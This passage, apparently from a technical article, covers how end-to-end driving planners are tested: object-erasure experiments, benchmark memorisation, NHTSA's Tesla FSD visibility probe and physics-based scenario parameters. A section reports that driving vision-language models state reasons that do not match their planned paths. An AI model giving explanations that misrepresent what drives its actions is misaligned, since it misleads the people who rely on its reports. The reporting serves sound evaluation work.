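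For comparison, Yang and colleagues replaced the planners' paths with the human driver's recorded path. They combined four safety measures into an index from −1 to 1 that shows how much safer a path is than the one planned without the pedestrian. The human path scored 0.57, and the planners scored between 0.00 and 0.10. The human score shows that a much stronger response was possible in these frames, but it is not the score a perfect planner would reach, because the driver may have had other reasons for choosing a different path.

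Standard scores did not reflect this. Erasing the pedestrian changed the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path by at most 0.07 metres. AutoVLA ranked first of the six on NAVSIM's score over all 783 Singapore scenes but fifth on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the path.

### When a model describes what it sees

Vision-language-action models can state a reason for their plan. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on three such models, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5, that erased the object each model had named as the reason for its manoeuvre. The editing method also removes shadows and reflections, since a shadow can reveal a vehicle that is no longer in the picture.

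After the edit, the models' text no longer described the erased object as present or relevant, but the planned path did not always change to match. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text first gave a stopped truck as the reason for moving right. With the edited images, it gave a vehicle entering from the right as the reason for moving left, yet the path stayed roughly the same. Text and path also disagreed without any edit. When Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move to one side, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 recordings, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path did so in 66 of 74.

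A correct description is therefore weak evidence that the plan takes an object into account. This extends a simulation result from Gerstenecker and colleagues, in which TF++ detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to drive on. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* also distinguishes hazards that the network fails to represent from hazards that it represents but that don't affect the path.

Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras completely, which moved the three models' paths by 2.6 to 3.3 metres on average. The models clearly use their images, but the erasures call into question whether they use the objects in those images that matter for safety.

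### Seven predictions for a second city

To test whether a planner's behavior on a small set of frames predicts its behavior elsewhere, Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions from the 88 Boston frames before calculating any results for the 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The test covers five planners because Alpamayo-1.5 replaced an earlier version after they registered the predictions.

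| Prediction | Result in Singapore |
|---|---|
| The filter moves every planner's path more than the pedestrian does | Held |
| The safety index stays below 0.15 for every planner, including the margin of error | Failed for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 |
| The ranking by planned distance stays similar | Held (rank correlation 0.90) |
| The ranking by steadiness stays similar, with SimLingo last | Held (rank correlation 0.60) |
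| More than 70% of individual values stay within the Boston margins of error | Failed (60%) |
| Planners whose paths shift in more unrelated directions under the two edits change less between the cities | Failed (the opposite occurred) |
| SimLingo collides most often, at nearly the same rate with and without the pedestrian | Held |

Steadiness here means that the plan hardly changes when the researchers erase a pedestrian who required no reaction. The prediction about steadiness only just held, because the correlation was exactly 0.60, the minimum required. With only five planners, a random ranking would have about a 9% chance (11 of 120 possible orderings) of reaching 0.60 and also putting SimLingo last.

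The failed prediction about the safety index matters less to a tester than the failure on individual values. The two planners scored 0.09 and 0.11, still far below the human path's score, but 148 frames were too few to rule out values above 0.15. A ranking or a broad verdict may carry over to another city, but a rate has to be measured again there. The data for both cities also come from the same collection and the same type of sensors, so results could differ again on a new vehicle.

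For every planner, 14 frames or fewer were enough to show that a ratio was below 1. Showing that a planner responds to danger takes hundreds of frames that require a reaction, and ordinary recordings contain few such frames.

### Earlier warnings about filters and cues

Both 2026 experiments build on older work. *DeepTest* (2017) added effects such as rain, fog and blur to road images and checked whether a driving network's outputs for the original and altered images still satisfied the rules that should relate them. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), the later DeepRoad paper objected that such filters cannot reproduce complex weather and used a generative network to create snow and rain instead. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) showed that giving a learner more information can make it drive worse, because the extra input may contain a shortcut, such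 as a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that ego status (the vehicle's own speed and similar values) dominated open-loop scores on nuScenes.

Ego status remains a strong cue in some newer models. According to *PixelPilot* (2026), the driving models OmniDrive and Impromptu-VLA have much lower errors with ego status alone than with images alone. PixelPilot has a lower error with images alone (0.71) than with ego status alone (0.90), so the dependence is avoidable.

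### Driving from memories of earlier trips

Löwens and colleagues tested what a planner can do when it knows the place as well as its ego status. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored features from other drives at the same spot. For NAVSIM, most of these drives took place several weeks before or after the test scene. The researchers then trained the planner further on the stored features, with five passes through the training data for NAVSIM and 20 for Bench2Drive. The table compares the resulting planner with DrivoR using cameras and DrivoR using ego status alone. Higher is better for every measure.

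| Benchmark | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

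RealEngine runs planners in realistic reconstructions of 14 NAVSIM scenes. The open-loop and closed-loop rows use the same scenes, and the planner with memories matched the cameras only in open loop. In closed loop, the recorded speed and acceleration help only with the first plan, because the planner's own driving determines these values afterward. The last row covers 21 tests with additional road users in the reconstructed scenes, which nobody could have predicted from an earlier drive. The planner with memories did worse than the planner without them, though that is too few tests to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

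On the first version of NAVSIM, the planner with memories avoided at-fault collisions almost as reliably as DrivoR with cameras (scoring 98.3 against 99.0), but its progress score was lower (86.0 against 90.0). It tended to drive slowly where traffic was usually dense, and a slow car meets few other vehicles in a four-second test. A detailed map in place of the memories raised the overall score from 72.9 to only 86.6, while a single stored drive raised it to 89.8. Features from a previous drive therefore appear to hold more than the road layout, such as how crowded a place tends to be.

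The initial speed and acceleration supply much of the rest, as in the earlier examples where the vehicle was already stopping when the test began. Bench2Drive removes this cue by starting every scenario with the vehicle at rest. A test that starts from a recording can instead set the vehicle's initial acceleration independently of what the human driver did. If the planner still brakes for the crosswalk or the car ahead, it must be using something besides the vehicle's initial motion.

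Even in Bench2Drive, a planner can pass some scenarios from memory, including a motorway cut-in where another car joins from a slip road. The planner with memories completed all five routes of this scenario without an infraction. It had learned to slow down at the merge whether or not a car was there. However finely a logical scenario varied that car's speed and gap, the planner might pass every test without detecting the car. Running the same route without the other car would expose this, because the planner would still slow down.

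### The benchmark and the network

Yang and colleagues changed the input without changing the networks, so their results show how those networks behave. Because Löwens and colleagues built a new planner with different input and further training, their result describes the benchmark. They explicitly limit their claim to the benchmark and warn against reading the result as evidence that cameras matter less on real roads.

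There is evidence that DrivoR with cameras uses the current scene. On Bench2Drive routes with pedestrians and cyclists, its driving score was 64.5, compared with 28.2 for the planner with memories. The gap was also large for sudden obstacles and cut-ins, where an earlier drive is of little help. A high NAVSIM score could come from a planner that uses the current scene or one that relies on memories of earlier drives. To find out which kind DrivoR is, a tester would have to erase road users from its input, as Yang and colleagues did with other planners.

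### Whether networks remember the streets

The planner with memories was explicitly given knowledge of the place. A camera-based network might store similar knowledge in its weights if it trained on the same streets it is tested on. Löwens and colleagues checked this by training DrivoR without data from Pittsburgh and testing it only there. Its score on the second version of NAVSIM rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In a comparable test on Bench2Drive, removing two towns from training left the driving score at about 61. Löwens and colleagues concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main reason for the high scores.

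Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, dispute this. They found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the cities into separate districts for training and testing, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. They trained each planner on both the original split and the new one, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The version trained on the original split may still have seen those locations in other drives.

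| Planner | Original division | Separate districts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Ego status only | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

The planner without sensors cannot recognise a place, so its loss roughly indicates the effect of other differences between the two training sets. The camera-based planners also lost points mainly where an earlier training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. For DrivoR, the gap was 4.0 points at such places and 0.3 points elsewhere. The share of scenes with a score of zero, such as those in which the planned path left the road, rose from 2.7% to 5.5%.

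The clearest sign that the planners memorize locations comes from the road maps that DiffusionDrive and LTF produce as a by-product of planning. About 65% of the mapped area was hidden from the cameras, yet planners trained on the original split mapped the hidden road almost as accurately as the visible road. A network using images from a single moment could hardly do this unless it had seen the location in training. Removing the training objective for maps did not close the gap in driving scores.

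Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment without Pittsburgh on recorded scenes from the first version of NAVSIM. DiffusionDrive and LTF lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Both teams' results can be correct, because they tested different planners and the second version of NAVSIM includes artificial views from positions beside the recorded path. Memory of a place may help less in those views, but Poh and colleagues leave that question open. The evidence for memorised places is stronger on the first version's recorded scenes, although DrivoR's figures come from one training run for each division.

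The result of a scenario test can also depend on whether the network has trained on a drive through the same spot, which descriptions of the traffic and the road don't include. Two identical junctions with identical cut-ins can produce different results because only one of them appears in the training recordings. A tester can add the distance to the nearest training drive to the parameter list, but only the developer has the data to fill it in. A tester without those data can use a road that opened after the developer finished recording.

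## Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Yang and colleagues compared plans that no car carried out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, provides detailed official material on crashes on public roads. It is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver watches the road and steps in when necessary. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021.

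### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a summary of four crashes. In each, a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. This is the last stage before it closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). NHTSA's opening summary for this stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, still with one death, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. The estimate of 3,203,754 is the number of cars equipped with FSD, not the number known to have failed.

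The main findings do not all apply to the same crashes:

| Finding | Crashes it covers |
|---|---|
| FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash | Those NHTSA had reviewed |
| FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | Additional crashes that came to light in Tesla's responses |
| A later software update "may have affected" the incident | Three of the nine, by Tesla's own analysis |

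The second finding can't describe all nine crashes in the same way, since one car struck a pedestrian. The third is weaker than it sounds, because an update can affect a crash without preventing it. Tesla began work on that update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

### The plainest crash as a logical scenario

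A car follows a straight road and another vehicle is in its lane. NHTSA's summaries give no speeds or distances, so the numbers here are illustrative:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated vehicle | 50–120 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Speed of the vehicle ahead | 0–100 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Gap at the start | 100–300 m | 250 m |
| Distance at which the cameras can pick out a vehicle | 30–300 m | 60 m |

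For the fatal crash, a pedestrian with a walking speed and direction would replace the vehicle ahead. The first three rows are ordinary traffic parameters, and the investigation is about the last row.

Suppose the car brakes at 5 m/s² and starts half a second after it detects the obstacle. From 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) it needs

27.8 × 0.5 + 27.8² / (2 × 5) = 13.9 + 77.2 = 91 metres.

In clear air the car detects the stationary vehicle from the start and stops with plenty of room. If fog delays detection until the vehicle is 60 metres away, the car has 46 metres left for braking and hits it at 63 km/h. Varying the initial gap doesn't help a tester find this failure, because the car stops in time at every gap from 100 to 300 metres in clear air and crashes at the same speed at every one of them in fog.

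The car could still avoid the crash by driving more slowly. With a detection distance of 60 metres, it can stop from 79 km/h. But it will slow down only if the software detects that this distance is too short for its current speed.

Visibility is also an obvious parameter. When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it anticipated poor visibility and developed a function to detect degraded camera views, which it sent to cars as a software update. Of the three shortfalls described at the beginning, these crashes come closest to a missing parameter, if the tests did leave visibility out. It is not clear from the regulator's summaries what Tesla tested before releasing the function.

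### Visibility for people and for cameras

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. This definition is awkward for a tester. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside it, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

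This definition suits a defect investigation, but it depends on how the condition affects the system. The same fog could count for a car with only cameras but not for one that also has radar, which works better in fog. Testers need a quantity they can measure without the car, such as the fog's density or the sun's angle to the camera.

In the letter, NHTSA asked for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the environmental parameters for each. Those distances would fill the last row of the scenario table. But they would not show how an end-to-end network responds to an object, because the network can detect an obstacle and still plan to drive on, as TF++ did in Fail2Drive.

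The range of that row is also open to dispute. A tester would normally take it from the operational design domain, but with FSD the driver is responsible for choosing that domain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) raised the concern that drivers may not know this. Tesla had also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", one of 15 public statements that the July letter asked the company to justify or clarify. If an owner may reasonably believe that statement, the tests have to include whiteouts.

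### A warning that has to come before the obstacle

A supervised system has a second way to prevent the crash, which is to alert the driver. Take the same car at 100 km/h, with a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, and who then brakes at 7 m/s². That takes

27.8 × 2.5 + 27.8² / (2 × 7) = 69 + 55 = 124 metres.

The cameras detect the obstacle at 60 metres, so an alert triggered by that detection comes too late. The software has to warn about the fog itself while the road still looks empty. The alerts that the regulator describes as coming "immediately before the crash" could not have given a driver enough time to respond.

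The July letter splits the delay into parts that Tesla could measure separately. It asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how soon it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off.

It also names two of the functions involved, a "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and a "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For both, it requests the counts of correct and false detections and the threshold that triggers them. The threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose the cameras are degraded during 2% of driving time:

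| Setting | Degraded time recognised | Clear time wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 1% | 34% |
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 7% |

Drivers may learn to ignore alerts from the sensitive setting, and the strict one misses almost a third of the dangerous time. The regulator is asking Tesla what it did to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and what it gave up in return. It is also asking why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024.

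### What the crashes cannot separate

A paired test would include a second run with the same car at the same spot in clear air, but the nine crashes have no such comparison. All nine happened in poor visibility, but this isn't evidence that poor visibility caused them, because the regulator included only crashes where visibility was poor.

To find out whether FSD crashes more often in poor visibility, an analyst would need the distance driven in each condition. If 10% of FSD's crashes and 2% of its mileage were in poor visibility, the crash rate there would be about five times the rate elsewhere. If drivers usually took over in fog, so that only 0.5% of the mileage was in poor visibility, the crash rate there would be 22 times the rate elsewhere. The July letter requests monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather.

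The stronger evidence for a link is technical. NHTSA says camera performance had deteriorated before the crashes, and it had discussed individual incidents with Tesla. But a low sun also blinds people, so a human driver might have hit some of the same vehicles.

The driver adds another difficulty. Let m be the probability that the driving software fails to avoid the obstacle, w the probability that an alert comes in time, and r the probability that a driver with a timely alert prevents the crash. Leaving aside drivers who notice the danger on their own, the probability of a crash is

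c = m × (1 − w × r)

Suppose the software fails in 2% of encounters, the alert comes in time in half of those cases, and the driver then prevents the crash 80% of the time. The driver prevents 40% of the crashes, so the crash rate is 2% × 0.6 = 1.2%. Software that fails in 1.2% of encounters and never warns the driver has the same crash rate, so crash counts alone don't distinguish the two systems, although the first drives considerably worse.

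NHTSA has also narrowed its question. In November 2024, it described the alleged defect as a failure to detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility, which would include continuing into fog at full speed. The 2026 version concerns the function that detects degraded cameras and whether it warns the driver appropriately. This narrower question may be easier to settle, and Tesla could address it with a better alert, without improving how the software drives in fog.

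### Which software was driving

The regulator asked Tesla for the FSD version in each crash in both information requests, but its public summaries don't list the versions. The investigation covers every version of FSD, so the nine cars may have run quite different software.

Tesla calls its current system end-to-end. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that Tesla announced version 15 on 21 November 2026 as "upgrading every part of the end-to-end driving network". The company had used that description since version 12, which reached customers in early 2024 and which Tesla presented as a single network that replaced hand-written code for city driving. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, so that car probably ran an older version, in which hand-written code still did part of the planning.

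That crash is stronger evidence against the cameras than against end-to-end driving, because a modular stack that relied on the same cameras could also have missed the pedestrian. The later crashes may be more relevant to end-to-end networks, but only if Tesla's answers show which versions were in use.

The choice of sensors may matter more than the design of the software. Tesla had given the regulator an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and in its July letter the regulator requested everything connected with it, including test records. Electrek guesses from the title that Tesla knew radar would detect what cameras miss, but the public has not seen the document. Elon Musk had told Electrek that ordinary radar makes the combined signal worse and that cameras alone would be safer, though he conceded that high-resolution radar would help.

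### Missing reports and late answers

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA was also reviewing six more recent incidents when it opened the engineering analysis.

Tesla also reported some crashes late. A US standing order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of November 2023 until 27 June 2024, seven months later. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of numerous Tesla reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

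The gaps may not be random. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a June 2026 letter that a car sends no data to Tesla's automated reporting if the crash destroys its communication system, so the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing. If thick fog leads to harder impacts, as in the worked example, crashes in the thickest fog would be among the worst.

Outsiders can see even less, because Tesla redacts its reports. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes two cars that had stopped on motorways with driver assistance recorded as engaged. Other vehicles then hit them from behind. Tesla withheld the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the approved operating area, so a reader can't tell whether FSD or the simpler Autopilot was active, or why the cars stopped. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot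 or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raised the same problem with federal records in November. None of these reports establishes a visibility problem, but they show how little of a scenario an outsider can reconstruct.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions. These include questions about the software version and impact speed in each crash, the "Radar Saves Us" material and the history of the driver alerts. Answers on detection distances and failsafe thresholds were still due on 12 August.

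Even complete answers may not be made public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (August 2025) shows that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version existed. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (March 2026), Tesla asked to keep data on eight reported incidents confidential, arguing that disclosure would reveal how its software works and how it investigates crashes.

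Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an October overview, lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the visibility case and shows no recall or closure. Tesla promises "more natural speed handling" in bad weather with Version 15, announced a month later, but that does not replace the detection distances the regulator requested.

### Reflective clothing on a test track

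A track test on real cars can supply the matched runs that road crashes lack. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a nighttime test of pedestrian braking in three 2023 models. Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) toward an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The testers varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothing, which ranged from plain black to outfits with reflective strips.

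| Car | Result |
|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | Hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs |
| Mazda CX-5 | Hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs |
| Subaru Forester | Avoided the dummy in all runs but one |

These systems were braking assistants, which intervene when a human driver fails to brake, not end-to-end driving networks. The test therefore provides no direct evidence about FSD.

It does show that the same crossing at the same speed can end differently because of what the pedestrian wears. Reflective strips help people recognise a pedestrian by the movement of the limbs, but IIHS concluded that they can make the pedestrian harder for some of these systems to detect. A tester who ranked clothing by how visible it is to people would have treated the reflective outfits as easy cases and perhaps left them out. Fog, by contrast, hampers both people and cameras, so a tester would expect it to cause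 trouble.

The Forester's result shows that a production car could cope with these outfits. The test cannot show why the Forester did better, because the three cars differ in both sensors and software.

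## Adding perception conditions to the scenario list

In the insurers' night test, adding just two parameters, street lighting and clothing, exposed a weakness in two of three production cars. This supports the best reply from defenders of logical scenarios, which is that if appearance matters, testers can list the conditions that degrade sensing, give each one a range, and vary them together with the speeds and distances. Engineers already have two well-developed ways to compile such a list. They can sort the contents of a traffic scene into layers, or work out from the physics of each sensor what might disturb it.

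### Six layers, one of them for weather and light

PEGASUS used a layer model to describe motorway scenes. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to cities by adding roadside structures, more types of road user and the states of traffic lights. The table gives the layers as listed in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022), with illustrative examples for a pedestrian crossing.

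| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance objects | Lane width, crosswalk markings |
| 2 | Roadside structures | House fronts, a bus shelter |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Cones around a construction site |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | The pedestrian, other cars |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Low sun, rain, fog |
| 6 | Digital information | Data that a traffic light broadcasts |

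The parameters in the cut-in example all belong to layers 1 and 4. Working through the other layers prompts a tester to think about fog, bus shelters and cones. But a dirty lens has no obvious place in the layer model, because it is part of the test vehicle, not its surroundings.

Naming a condition also doesn't specify how the vehicle should behave in it. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) combines the layers with an illustrative list of 21 driving behaviours to generate families of scenarios. The paper, written at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, requires larger gaps for lane changes in rain, fog and darkness. A tester who adds weather to a logical scenario may therefore have to change the pass criterion too.

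The layers also structure the testing effort without reducing it, as Elster, Linnhoff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fundamental Design Criteria for Logical Scenarios in Simulation-based Safety Validation*.

### Disturbances derived from physics

The word "rain" is not enough for an engineer, who needs to know that rain weakens radar signals and reduces tyre grip. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) therefore starts from what a vehicle has to do and identifies what can physically interfere with each step.

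| Step | Disturbance | Physical basis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Perception disturbance | Visible light for cameras, radio waves for radar, infrared light for lidar | Fog, low sun, a dirty lens |
| Decision | Traffic disturbance | Road geometry and the movement of other road users | A cut-in |
| Operation | Vehicle-dynamics disturbance | Forces on the body and tyres | Crosswind, ice |

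According to the association, traffic recordings alone are not enough because public recordings consist mainly of images and trajectories, which often don't show why a perception error occurred.

ISO 34502 uses a similar division. A Japanese project proposed the standard, according to Japan's economy ministry (METI, 2021). The standard covers only motorways and similar roads, and its separate annexes on critical traffic, perception and vehicle control scenarios are non-binding guidance (ISO, 2022). The Japanese association has since extended its own framework to general roads, and the framework's 2026 edition added pedestrian scenarios.

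The association looks for causes of perception disturbances in the vehicle and its sensors, the surroundings, and the object the vehicle has to recognise. It then lists how each type of sensor can fail. For radar and lidar, the failures include signals that are too weak and unwanted reflections. For cameras, the list covers each stage from the lens, image sensor and image processing to the software that detects, classifies and tracks objects.

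A large table for each sensor has the causes as rows and the failure mechanisms as columns, with ratings for small, medium and large effects. These are some of the ratings:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun shining into the sensor | Medium | Large | None |
| Dense fog | Large | Large | Small |
| Heavy rain | Large | Large | Medium |
| Mud on the sensor | Large | Large | Medium |

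The ratings are expert judgements, and the lidar rating for low sun covers direct light from any natural source. They still show why one weather parameter cannot work for every vehicle.

The association treats causes that act through the same mechanism as interchangeable. Testers can choose any one whose range is at least as severe as anything the vehicle will meet in its operating conditions. They also consider which cause they can reproduce most reliably.

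Physics can also supply numbers. Elster and colleagues calculate how far away a radar can detect a pedestrian. In dry air, the maximum range r depends on the reflectivity σ as

r ∝ σ^(1/4)

A pedestrian who reflects one sixteenth as much energy is therefore detectable only up to half the distance. Rain shortens the range further, by an amount that engineers can calculate from the rainfall rate. The rate, from 0 to 100 millimetres per hour in their example, then becomes a parameter of the logical scenario.

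### From a triggering condition to a test

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without any component malfunctioning. The 2022 edition extended the standard to all levels of driving automation (ISO, 2022). A triggering condition is a condition in a scenario that causes hazardous behaviour in a fault-free system. Glare is a triggering condition for a car that keeps going when it can't detect what is ahead, but perhaps not for one that slows down in time.

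The standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain. Engineers try to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. For a known one, they can build a test in five steps:

1. Name the hazardous behaviour. The car does not brake for a person crossing the road.
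2. Look for a weakness that could cause it. The camera cannot separate the person from a bright background.
3. Name the condition that exposes the weakness. The sun is low and close to the person in the image.
4. Put the condition into a traffic scenario and give every parameter a range.
5. Run the tests. If the car fails, improve the software, add another sensor or exclude the condition from the operating conditions, and test again.

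### Low sun behind a pedestrian

Each pixel of a camera collects charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, up to a limit. When the sun is in the picture, a short exposure turns the pedestrian into a dark shape, while a long one turns the sky around them white. Dust on the windscreen and reflections inside the lens also scatter sunlight across the image. If B is the brightness of the background, P that of the pedestrian and S that of the scattered light, the contrast between them is

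(B − P) / (B + P + 2S)

Suppose the background has a brightness of 4,000 candela per square metre and the pedestrian 1,000. Without scattered light, the contrast is 0.6. Scattered light that adds 10,000 to both reduces the contrast to 0.12, a fifth of the original value, although the pedestrian and the road look unchanged from any other direction.

The association takes the ranges for such conditions from legal limits, such as the closure of roads when visibility falls below 50 metres, or from statistics, such as those on the sun's height above the horizon. The camera's field of view narrows the range for the sun. A camera that covers 30 degrees vertically, centred on the horizon, has the sun in view only when the sun is lower than 15 degrees.

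The first four parameters below follow the association's list for pedestrian scenarios, with the walking direction fixed at a right angle to the road. The remaining six describe perception conditions. All values are illustrative.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 30–60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Walking speed | 0.8–2.0 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Distance of the car when the pedestrian sets off | 20–60 m | 40 m |
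| Distance from the pedestrian to the car's path | 1–5 m | 3 m |
| Height of the sun | 0–15° | 5° |
| Sideways angle between the sun and the pedestrian | 0–20° | 0° |
| Share of light that the clothing reflects | 5–80% | 20% |
| Share of the windscreen covered by dirt | 0–20% | 5% |
| Visibility in haze | 1–20 km | 10 km |
| Wetness of the road | Dry to fully wet | Dry |

In the concrete scenario, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 26 metres to stop. To stop short of the crossing point, it must therefore recognise the pedestrian within about one second of them setting off.

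The association requires the vehicle to avoid collisions at least as well as a competent and careful driver, even during the disturbance. This criterion applies to the whole system, so a camera failure is acceptable if another sensor makes up for it. The criterion goes further than UN Regulation No. 157, which does not require a test of a difficult cut-in in glare. Disturbances can also make a vehicle detect something that isn't there, so testers should repeat the run without the pedestrian and check that the vehicle drives on.

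The association does not set uniform tests for anticipation, such as keeping away from a truck whose load looks loose, because it regards this as a matter of competition between manufacturers. But a test with glare can require anticipation. If glare shortens the recognition distance to 20 metres, the car can stop in time only from 43 km/h or less, so it has to slow down before the pedestrian moves. A run that begins at 50 km/h and 40 metres from the crossing point leaves no time for that. A longer approach into the sun would give a cautious car time to slow down.

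A proving ground can supply only a few such runs. Around the equinox in Tokyo, the sun takes about 75 minutes to sink from 15 degrees to the horizon. At five minutes per run, a clear evening allows 15 runs. The rest have to be done in a simulator that reproduces the glare faithfully.

### Failures with nothing wrong in the image

The physical method covers glare, dirt, hidden objects and low contrast well, but it cannot predict an association that a network learned from its training data. ISO acknowledges a closely related limitation in ISO 34502, whose scenario analysis considers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not the limits of a machine-learning algorithm that classifies objects. This lets a regulator apply the same analysis to different vehicles. For limits specific to an individual system, ISO refers engineers to an analysis under ISO 21448 and the ISO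 26262 series. That division is reasonable, but an end-to-end network has few separate parts for engineers to analyse.

The Japanese association goes slightly further. Its camera table has a column headed "Not in learning data", for objects the software cannot classify because its training data contained nothing like them. Shortcuts are a different problem, because networks learn them from examples that were in the training data, often in large numbers.

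PlanT 2.0's reliance on traffic cones illustrates this. A camera-based network that relied on cones in the same way could fail at a construction site where they had been removed. An engineer looking for physical disturbances would rate that scene as easy because the obstacle would be in clear view.

The Japanese framework's scope also makes such failures harder to find. It evaluates only events that are both preventable and foreseeable, where foreseeable means that past cases, the circumstances or expert knowledge would normally lead someone to expect them. A careful driver could avoid a construction site without cones, so a crash there is preventable. But nobody would expect the missing cones to cause a crash until a test or an earlier crash had revealed how the network responds. The association wants manufacturers to collect unforeseen events and use them to improve their systems, but this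 adds such cases to the list only after they have occurred.

Even when the list contains the right condition, engineers may expect the wrong failure. The association's camera table rates dirt or an object covering a traffic sign as a large disturbance and links it to missed detections. In the Fail2Drive routes with altered stop signs, SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped in the wrong place, so a test that checked only detection would have passed it. Judging the whole system, as the association's rule requires, would have exposed the problem, which is a good reason to keep that rule when the vehicle has no separate detection stage.

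Random tests can find some unknown critical scenarios, and ISO 34502 includes an annex on running them within set constraints for this purpose. But they can only combine elements that the scenario generator can change. If the generator always places a warning sign in front of a construction site, running more random tests will not show what happens without one.

### 156 million combinations

With ten values for each of the four traffic parameters in the low-sun example and five for each of the six perception parameters, the number of concrete scenarios is

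10⁴ × 5⁶ = 10,000 × 15,625 = 156,250,000.

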